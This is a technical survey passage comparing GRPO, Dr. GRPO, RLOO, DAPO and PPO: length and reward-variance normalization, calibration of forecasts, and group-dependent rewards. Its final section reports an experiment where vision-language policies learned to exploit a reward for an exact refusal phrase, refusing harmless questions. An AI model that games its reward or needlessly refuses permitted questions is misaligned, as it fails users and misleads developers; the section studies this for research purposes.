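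| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | Best of three earlier remedies | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

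SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings. On instructions, Dr. GRPO left both policies worse than before training. The largest gain was on summaries with Pythia 1B, where Dr. GRPO reached a win rate of 55.8% during training, then fell to 21.0%. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%, so it mostly prevented the later collapse. An independent judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave lower win rates but also favored SignCert-PO, 43.7% to 13.3%.

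The share of wrong signs grew during training with Dr. GRPO and stayed much lower with SignCert-PO, as the theory predicts. But SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, since true quality collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak. The team also chose every method's settings using the stronger model's judgments on the evaluation prompts, and a developer working with real human preferences couldn't easily consult such a judge.

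Making the baseline more precise with larger groups didn't improve Dr. GRPO's final win rate on the Pythia 1B summaries. With the batch size held constant, the win rate was 26.2% with groups of 4, 21.0% with groups of 8 and 23.2% with groups of 16. Improving the reward by periodically retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses raised the win rate to 57.6%, without any correction to Dr. GRPO's advantages.

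## How GRPO weights long answers and hard prompts

GRPO divides by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes its average update differ from the plain policy gradient. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both divisions bias training. Dividing by length affects how long right and wrong answers become, and dividing by the standard deviation affects which prompts the policy learns most from.

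### Division by response length

Suppose two wrong answers to a prompt both have an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other is 1,000. GRPO divides each answer's summed token loss by the answer's length, so both answers get the same total weight, and each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the weight of a token in the shorter one. Dr. GRPO divides every answer's sum by the same constant, here 1,000, so each token gets the same weight in both answers.

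| Wrong answer | GRPO, per token | GRPO, total | Dr. GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.01 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 | −0.001 | −1 |

GRPO penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. It also reinforces each token of a right answer more strongly when the answer is shorter.

One can also read the division as a change to the reward. Leaving clipping and the standard deviation aside, GRPO's average update is the one REINFORCE would make if a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens earned

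$$\frac{R-b}{|y|}$$

where $b$ is the average reward on that prompt. If half the answers are correct, a right answer earns 0.005 at 100 tokens and 0.0005 at 1,000, while a wrong one earns −0.005 and −0.0005. The best response is a short right answer and the worst is a short wrong one. The policy can learn to write longer only when it is likely to fail if the prompt or the text so far gives some sign of that.

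*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that length bias matters little in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. It found a stronger effect in GSPO, where right answers dominate the updates and responses get shorter. Even if the average length stays steady, though, wrong answers may be getting longer while right ones get shorter.

DAPO uses a third rule, dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) objects that this makes the balance between right and wrong answers depend on their lengths. If the wrong answers are twice as long on average, they get twice the total weight. But the plain policy gradient does the same, since a longer answer has more tokens to update, so it is debatable whether this is a bias.

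### Whether wrong answers grow

Liu and colleagues measured response lengths on 500 mathematics questions for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained with GRPO, and for its base model.

| Answers | Base model, characters | R1-Zero, characters |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Wrong answers were much longer than right ones both before and after training. Both grew about eightfold, so these averages don't show that GRPO lengthened wrong answers more than right ones. The averages also mix different questions. Training had corrected most of the base model's mistakes, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the remaining wrong answers came from harder questions, which need more reasoning.

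Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward gains slowed, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter and its accuracy was about the same. But Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

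Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of GRPO's averaging over each response. They compared it with DAPO's averaging over all tokens and kept the division by the standard deviation in both cases. With GRPO's rule, Qwen3 1.7B Base's wrong answers were much longer than its right ones, and training was unstable. Training was stable with both rules for a model of similar size that had already learned to write long reasoning.

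Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much response lengths vary, since more variation makes the token weights more unequal. Among the base model's responses to the same prompt, the standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean, compared with 0.45 times for the other model.

The effect can also be small. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to grade-school problems from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct answers at 212, though the sample was only 100 problems. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) discusses measurements in which longer answers were less often correct even in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it describes as not trained with GRPO. The pattern was stronger in two models trained with GRPO or a variant, so GRPO may strengthen a tendency that has other causes.

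Training can still change response length after the division by response length is removed. *Cliff* (2026) proves that when every token gets its response's full advantage, a group pushes toward longer responses only if its right answers are longer on average than its wrong ones, and toward shorter responses if its right answers are shorter. Length then changes because it is correlated with success, which a policy gradient should respond to.

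### Length pressure in PPO

PPO's published objective doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. Some of this code predates GRPO. The researchers suspect that developers carried the division over from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length and dividing by it only rescales the loss by a constant.

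This length bias does not come from lacking a critic, since *Open-Reasoner-Zero* trained with one and its code was among the five with the bias. If the PPO and GRPO versions in a comparison both average the loss over each response, both will have the bias.

PPO's KL penalty can also affect answer length, because every extra token adds to the total subtracted from the reward. Suppose the penalty averages 0.0005 per token and a correct answer gets a reward of 1. After the penalty, a correct answer of 200 tokens gets 0.9, and one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.5. Because the penalty is part of the reward, it enters the advantages, and PPO favors the shorter answer.

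GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. If the loss also averages over each response, both answers above have the same average penalty. The gradient of this term adjusts each token's probability toward the reference model's, but it doesn't include the penalties on later tokens, so a token gets no extra penalty for prolonging the response. RLOO runs that put the penalty in the reward, as Ahmadian and colleagues did, should have the same length pressure as PPO. Many runs with verifiers have no KL penalty and therefore don't have this pressure.

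### Division by the standard deviation

With rewards of 0 and 1, the effect of GRPO's other division has a simple formula. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, the mean reward is $p$ and the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

A right answer is $1-p$ above the mean and a wrong one is $p$ below it. Dividing both by the standard deviation gives

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

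Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, use the same formula to describe how GRPO adjusts to a prompt's difficulty. For groups of eight, it gives these values:

| Correct answers | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | RLOO, right | RLOO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |

Under both methods, the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage. GRPO's advantages are 1.75 times RLOO's in the evenly split group and 2.65 times RLOO's in the two lopsided groups. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore raises the weight of the lopsided groups by about half, relative to the evenly split one. This favors prompts that the policy nearly always solves as much as those it nearly always fails. The division also has a separate effect on forecasts of uncertain events.

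An evenly split group still produces the strongest update, other things being equal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved this by adding up the advantages. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the right answers, $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the wrong ones, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Leaving clipping and length aside, the group's update is

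$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \sigma^2\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

A group with one correct answer in eight has a reward standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an evenly split group. If the average gradients of correct and incorrect answers differ by the same amount in both groups, the first group's update is 66% as large as the second's under GRPO and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO.

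With very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate $p$ across prompts, and GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Under GRPO, raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% therefore counts about 1.9 times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%, and exactly as much as raising it from 90% to 95%.

### Groups with nothing to compare

When all rewards in a group are equal, GRPO's advantage formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the advantages are zero, as they are with RLOO.

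The policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward, which limits how much weight hard prompts can gain. If each answer succeeds with probability $p$, all rewards in a group of $G$ answers are equal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 5%, this happens in 66% of groups of eight.

Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that includes Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on each. On average, 44% of groups of eight answers would have equal rewards. With groups of 64, the share would still be 17%, including the 11% of problems that the model either never or always solved in 64 attempts. DAPO discards groups with equal rewards and samples others to replace them.

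With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, a common size, they accounted for 17.0% under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. So at that size, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards shifts less than 3% of the total update to these problems.

### Shared openings and the optimizer

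In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) analyzed ten GRPO-style methods mathematically and found that dividing by length also affects the openings that responses share. Responses to one prompt often begin with the same words. If the whole group shares an opening and every response has equal weight per token, the opening's contributions to the update cancel out, because the group's advantages sum to zero.

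GRPO divides each answer's update by its length, so the updates from right and wrong answers no longer cancel on the tokens they share. Suppose a right answer of 100 tokens has an advantage of +1 and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has an advantage of −1. Each token of their shared opening gets +0.01 from the right answer and −0.001 from the wrong one, so the update makes the opening more likely. If the right answer were the longer one, the update would make the opening less likely, although it leads to success and failure equally often in both cases. Early tokens affect everything after them, so this could change more than length, but Fontana and colleagues didn't measure this effect in training.

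AdamW, the standard optimizer for this kind of training, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes both Dr. GRPO's gradients and this estimate 100 times as large, so the update stays the same. The update does change if the loss includes a KL penalty, which doesn't grow with the rewards. It can also change if AdamW's stabilizing constant is large compared with the gradients. PyTorch sets this constant to $10^{-8}$ by default, but some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$.

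AdamW therefore cancels the constant factor by which RLOO and Dr. GRPO differ, but not GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that division changes the weight of one group relative to another.

AdamW also has momentum, which keeps moving the weights in the direction of recent gradients. Clipping removes a token's gradient once the token's probability has changed enough, but momentum continues the movement. With common settings and no new gradient, the first step after clipping is still about 92% as large as the last one before it, and the fifth is about 66% as large. In a real run, other tokens supply new gradients, so the overshoot will vary. PPO uses the same clipping and can have the same problem. The problem doesn't arise when the algorithm makes only one update per batch.

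The loss is a poor measure of progress. GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so at the first update on a batch, the reward part of the loss equals the sum of the advantages, which is zero however good the responses are. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so each advantage is multiplied by the response's length, and the loss mostly indicates whether the better responses are longer.

### Effects on accuracy

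Ordinary accuracy comparisons show little difference with or without the division by the standard deviation. The mathematics scores in the table are averages over five benchmarks, and the tool-use scores are averages over five runs.

| Source and task | Without the division | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics, 1.5B | 46.2 (RLOO) | 47.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics, 7B | 57.0 (RLOO) | 57.4 |
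| *GDPO*, tool use, 1.5B | 29.3 | 30.2 |

*GDPO* (2026) studies training with several rewards at once. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a smaller test, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, compared with 52.6% for GRPO with one seed. Dr. GRPO's lead is about as large as the difference between its own two seeds.

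Unreliable rewards may be an exception. When Zhu and colleagues took answer keys from a model's majority vote, GRPO did much worse than Dr. GRPO. The binary-reward formula may explain why. If the majority answer is wrong and seven of eight responses repeat it, GRPO gives the one correct response an advantage of −2.65. Dr. GRPO gives it −0.88, a smaller penalty even relative to the advantages in an evenly split group.

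In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the division by the standard deviation. When a policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds on a prompt, its success rate changes slowly as the weights change, so a larger step is safe. Near a success rate of 50%, the slope can change quickly, and the same step might overshoot. They proved, for a simplified policy, that this curvature is at most proportional to the reward variance $p(1-p)$. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore adapts the step size to each prompt.

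Their proof that GRPO learns faster also assumes exact gradients and prompts whose updates don't interfere. In a real run, the prompts' gradients were nearly independent at first but became increasingly coupled. The results partly support the theory. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the division raised training accuracy after 300 steps by about 3 points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. The gap had narrowed by step 500. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the division made no clear difference across three seeds.

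Bay and Yearick saw a similar pattern in their simulation, which gave each of 6,000 prompts its own one-parameter policy. On the hardest quarter of prompts, the success rate reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. However, $\sigma$ never exceeds 0.5 with these rewards, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. If the two runs used the same learning rate, some of GRPO's lead came from taking larger steps.

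Removing the division can do more harm when there are several rewards. In the *GDPO* experiment, one reward was for correct tool calls and another for correct format. GRPO raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 5% to 76%. Without the division, that share fell to 0%, although accuracy barely changed. Normalizing each reward separately gave the highest accuracy and the highest share of correctly formatted responses, 81%.

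Answer length can also affect accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B Base with and without a length penalty. The best penalized version scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the unpenalized one scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. In most of their tests, as answers grew longer, the most common answer to each problem was correct more often, but individual answers differed from it more often. On the harder AIME 2025, this model's accuracy kept rising with length, so the best length depends on the problems.

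### Effects on diversity

There is much less evidence on diversity. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a reward with a bonus for answers that differ from the others in the group. At one group size, the best answer's predicted final share was 0.875 without division by the standard deviation and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division reached 0.695. At another group size, the predicted shares were almost identical (0.813 and 0.814). Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore change how varied a policy's answers remain, but this experiment tested it only with a reward that favored variety.

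## Overconfident forecasts after GRPO training

GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight, with little visible effect on accuracy. The division can do much more harm when the policy has to state a probability. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast events with random outcomes, such as laboratory experiments. The models trained with GRPO became almost certain of outcomes that were far from certain, while those trained with PPO, RLOO or GRPO without the division did not.

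In each run, the policy output a probability $\hat p$ that the answer would be yes. Its reward was the log-likelihood of the answer that occurred, which is $\log \hat p$ for yes and $\log(1-\hat p)$ for no. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating the true probability. The negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), is also a proper scoring rule. Maximizing the expected reward should therefore produce calibrated forecasts, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

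### The two experiments

The first experiment used artificial data and a policy much simpler than a language model. Bereket and Leskovec assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, gave each category a random probability that the answer was yes, and used that probability to draw each question's answer. The policy took only the category as input and produced a single token, a probability from 0.01 to 0.99.

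In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real gene experiments. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of all genes changed in individual cells. The prompt named one of the 2,000 genes and 15 others that mark a pattern of cell activity. The model gave a probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the gene would strongly affect the pattern. The effect was strong in half of the examples, and the test used genes absent from the training data.

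Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into ten bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean forecast and the share of its events that happened, giving larger bins more weight. AUC measures how well the forecasts rank positive cases above negative ones. Accuracy measures only how often the forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

| Method | ECE, artificial | ECE, genes | AUC, artificial | AUC, genes | Accuracy, artificial | Accuracy, genes |
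|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all four methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The missing critic didn't cause GRPO's overconfidence, because RLOO and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of rewards also have no critic, and they were about as well calibrated as PPO. Clipping didn't cause it either. In the artificial task, tightening the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.001 left GRPO's ECE at 0.239 and every other method's below 0.01. The PPO runs used the unbiased form of the advantage (λ = 1), so they don't show how a bad critic would affect calibration when PPO bootstraps.

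In the gene task, GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in training. Bereket and Leskovec still evaluated the GRPO model after as many steps as the other methods, to see where it would converge. Stopping earlier would probably have given a less overconfident model.

### Why normalization favors extreme forecasts

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.99. The same outcome determines both scores.

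| Outcome | Chance | Score of 0.7 | Score of 0.99 | Advantage of 0.99, mean subtracted | Advantage of 0.99, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 70% | −0.36 | −0.01 | +0.17 | +1 |
| Doesn't happen | 30% | −1.20 | −4.61 | −1.70 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.61 | −1.39 | −0.39 | +0.40 |

The forecast of 0.99 scores slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. With only the mean subtracted, its average advantage is −0.39, so training makes it less likely. RLOO doubles this to −0.78. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between the scores and preserves only which forecast scored higher. The 0.99 forecast scores higher 70% of the time, so its average advantage becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training makes it more likely.

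With the Brier score, the advantage is −0.04 without the division and again +0.4 with it. After the division, in a group of two, the forecast closer to the outcome gets +1 and the other gets −1 under any proper scoring rule. If the event has probability $p$, the higher forecast's average advantage is therefore $2p-1$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half.

Larger groups behave in the same way if their forecasts are close together. The score then rises roughly in a straight line with the forecast if the event happens, and falls roughly in a straight line if it doesn't. At a forecast of 0.7, the log score gains about 1.43 per unit of increase in the first case and loses 3.33 in the second. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cancel exactly ($0.7 \times 1.43 = 0.3 \times 3.33$), which is why an honest forecaster has no reason to move. Normalization removes both slopes and leaves

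$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i] \approx (2p-1)\,\frac{\hat p_i - \text{mean}(\hat p)}{\text{std}(\hat p)}$$

GRPO raises forecasts for events that are more likely than not and lowers them for events that are less likely than not, whatever the current forecast, so training no longer stops at the correct one.

The policies in the artificial task did this, ending at the highest available forecast for categories with a probability above one half and at the lowest for the rest. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above one half average 0.75. A forecast of 0.99 for all of them is 0.24 too high on average, which matches the measured ECE of 0.239.

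GRPO's push toward extreme forecasts depends on how spread out the policy's forecasts are. Bereket and Leskovec estimated average advantages for an event with probability 0.7. When the policy chose evenly among all forecasts, GRPO's advantages were close to the correct ones. Once its forecasts clustered around 0.7, GRPO overestimated the advantages of more extreme forecasts, and the error grew as the policy became more confident. A training run can therefore approach the right probabilities and then overshoot them.

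### Forecasting news events

Developers training models to predict real events had already seen this overconfidence. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the negative Brier score as the reward. With GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. The share fell to 7.9% when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

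Without the division, some answers mixed Chinese and English or broke into gibberish. The team added penalties for such text and trained on about 100,000 more questions. A version that subtracted only the group mean then reached an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the original model. Averaging seven forecasts from a version with a learned baseline gave an ECE of 0.062. These results suggest that good calibration doesn't require a critic.

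Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. Let $q_k$ be the correct probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence the model has found, and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the policy's scores if $k$ happens. They proved that in very large groups, normalized GRPO updates the policy as if the correct probabilities were

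$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant in GRPO's denominator. If a policy forecasts 0.7 and 0.99 equally often for the event above, this target is 0.96 instead of 0.7.

The target depends on the policy and can be more or less extreme than the true probabilities. It is more extreme if the likelier outcomes have smaller score spreads. But if the policy's forecasts cluster around 0.3 for an event with probability 0.7, the target is only about 0.5. The target can also favor the wrong outcome. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the policy's scores vary four times as much when the first happens as when either of the others does. The target is then 20%, 48% and 32%. The spreads and the target change as the policy does, so the formula describes the next update, not where training will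 end.

For its main training runs, the project subtracted the group mean and left out the division. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, searched for news and forecast each event on several dates before it was resolved. Its Brier score on new events improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.

Ye and colleagues also trained with and without the division under two different rewards:

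| Reward | Division | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Unusable forecasts, of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Both runs with the division ended with worse Brier scores than the untrained model. Unusable forecasts, which got the worst possible score, account for roughly half of the Brier gap in the first pair. The second pair has a similar gap without that complication. On forecasts that were usable in both runs of a pair, the division significantly worsened both scores, while accuracy didn't differ significantly. The forecasts had become too sharp, as in the experiments by Bereket and Leskovec.

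The proof assumes that all forecasts in a group use the same evidence. In these runs, each attempt did its own search, so the theory only approximates what happened.

When forecasts are close together, normalization also makes all smooth proper scoring rules nearly equivalent. Without it, the choice of rule can matter. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B under five proper scoring rules, using Dr. GRPO without this normalization to preserve each rule's incentives. All five runs lowered ECE from the original model's 0.110, to between 0.043 with the log score and 0.095 with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. Average response length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens, although none of the rules scored length. The main comparison used one run per rule, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

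### Questions with certain answers

This mechanism matters less for math problems. A model that can work out the answer should be nearly certain of it, so pushing its confidence up does little harm. In forecasting, every score in a group depends on the same outcome, so the standard deviation by which GRPO divides changes with that outcome. In a group of responses to a math problem, some answers may be right and others wrong, and GRPO divides all their rewards by the same number, so it can't shrink the penalties for confident mistakes relative to the gains from confident correct answers within that group.

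Models trained on such questions can still become overconfident for another reason. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence, so the model loses nothing by guessing. Changing the baseline can't add an incentive to state confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtracted the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from this reward and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a modified GRPO. On HotpotQA questions, some with key paragraphs removed, ECE was 0.03 with the combined reward and 0.37 with the usual one. Accuracy was similar, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On six other datasets, the usual reward raised average ECE from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward lowered it to 0.21.

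Dividing by the standard deviation can still interfere with answerable questions if the size of a penalty carries information. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) examines training in which the prompt sets a confidence target and wrong answers are penalized more when the target is higher. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets either −1 or −9, depending on the target. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, GRPO gives them the same advantages with either penalty. Few groups kept any direct signal about the size of the penalty, and the policy largely ignored the target. The paper's remedy is again to subtract the mean without dividing.

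### Rewards that depend on the other responses

Bay and Yearick attribute GRPO's change of objective to dividing by the group's standard deviation, and treat subtracting the group mean as harmless. That holds for ordinary rewards, where each response is scored independently of the others. But some developers reward a response for differing from the others in its group, or for helping the group reproduce the range of opinions in a population. Each response then affects its own baseline by changing the other responses' rewards.

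Suppose a group contains three identical answers and one different one, and each answer gets a bonus equal to the share of the others it differs from. The odd answer gets 1. Its presence also gives each of the other three a bonus of 1/3, so it adds 2 to the group's total. RLOO subtracts the average of the other rewards, which is 1/3 only because the odd answer is there, and so gives it an advantage of 2/3, a third of its real contribution. Dr. GRPO's advantage is smaller than RLOO's by the usual constant factor.

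*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that this changes the average update as well as the noise. GRPO trains the model to produce responses that beat the others in their group, even when the developer wants the group as a whole to do well. With two responses per prompt, both get the same bonus for differing from each other, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The bonus keeps a third of its proper weight with four responses and three sevenths with eight. The paper's alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it causes in the whole group's reward.

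The paper tested this on survey questions from many countries. A 9-billion-parameter model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers over many samples would match the country's distribution. The table shows what the theory predicts for a question on which 60% of people choose one of two answers. The last column shows the measured error on new questions, calculated as the sum of squared differences between the model's answer shares and the real ones. GRPO here doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

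| Method | Responses per question | Predicted share for the 60% answer | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.197 |
| GRPO | 2 | 100% | 0.491 |
| GRPO | 4 | 80% | 0.181 |
| GRPO | 8 | 73% | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | 2 | 70% | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 60% | 0.081 |

With two responses per question, GRPO moved the model much further from public opinion than it was before training. On about 97% of test items, at least nine in ten of its samples gave the same answer. Adding the division made little difference. With it, the error was 0.508 for groups of two and 0.207 for groups of four. In a simpler task where the researchers could read the policy's probabilities directly, the probabilities it gave to four options after training differed from the theory's predictions by at most 0.018 in total.

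Here the group baseline causes the problem, unlike in the forecasting experiments. REINFORCE did better because its baseline didn't depend on the other responses to the same question. A critic's baseline wouldn't depend on them either if its only input were the prompt and the response so far, so PPO at λ = 1 should push the policy toward the same result as REINFORCE. The paper didn't test this by training a policy with a critic. Even REINFORCE doesn't account for how a response affects the other responses' rewards.

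The same thing happened in open-ended writing, where the reward was a response's quality multiplied by a bonus for differing from the other response. Among ten answers to a prompt, the untrained model gave an average of 4.33 distinct ones, GRPO gave 2.65 and Team-GRPO gave 4.56. GRPO's first answers had the highest average quality, at 9.04, compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO and 7.58 before training. Doubling the weight of the diversity bonus reduced GRPO's distinct answers from 3.19 to 2.65, because the larger bonus only magnified the quality differences between the two responses. When asked to pick a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model chose 23 in seven of ten attempts.

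## One exploitable reward under GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on a reward that was very easy to exploit. GRPO's policies exploited it less than RLOO's at every model size. The researchers attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the same step that made forecasts overconfident.

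### The refusal-phrase test

The models were 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. A good model would answer the harmless questions in the data set and refuse the risky ones. The reward did not depend on the question or the image. It was +5 for one exact phrase, "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", and −1 for other responses.

The paper's appendix adds two rules. A response that contained "sorry" or "cannot" without matching the phrase got +1, and any response over 15 words lost half a point for every 5 extra words.

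A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether each response was reward hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic answer. Its inputs included the image, a reference answer and a label for the question's risk. It also scored responses from before and after reinforcement learning, and comparing those scores gives the share that got worse.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate | All responses, share worse | Harmless questions, share worse at 2B | Same, at 8B |
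|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48% to 53% | 62% to 75% | – | – |
| RLOO | 67% to 68% | 62% to 85% | 79.5% | 86.1% |
| DAPO | 67.2% (2B), 48.5% (4B), 45.5% (8B) | – | 78.2% | 73.9% |

According to the abstract, GRPO is consistently the most resistant to hacking, but DAPO had the lowest hacking rate at 8 billion parameters. DAPO's rate may be only 2.5 points lower than GRPO's. With 500 test questions, each rate has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the two are roughly tied. GRPO's lead of 14 to 20 points over RLOO is too large to come from sampling the test questions. GRPO still made most responses worse than they were before training.

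### Whether normalization dilutes the reward

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards, while RLOO passes them on efficiently. Suppose one of eight responses is the exact phrase, with a reward of 5, and the others are short answers, with a reward of −1 each. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other seven responses, −1, so the phrase's advantage is 6. GRPO subtracts the group mean of −0.25 and divides by the standard deviation of 1.98, which gives 2.65. The table adds three other groups that the full reward rules allow.

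| Group of eight | Rewards | RLOO, best response | GRPO, best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact phrase, seven short answers | 5 and −1 | 6.00 | 2.65 |
| One exact phrase, seven 65-word answers | 5 and −6 | 11.00 | 2.65 |
| Four exact phrases, four short answers | 5 and −1 | 3.43 | 1.00 |
| One near match, seven short answers | 1 and −1 | 2.00 | 2.65 |

GRPO shrinks the large differences but enlarges the small one in the last row. When no response in a group contains the exact phrase yet, GRPO reinforces a step toward it more strongly than RLOO does. In any group of eight responses, RLOO's advantage equals GRPO's multiplied by 8/7 of the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so GRPO's advantages are smaller only when that standard deviation exceeds 7/8. Dividing every reward by 10 would leave the exploit unchanged but give GRPO the larger advantages in all four groups.

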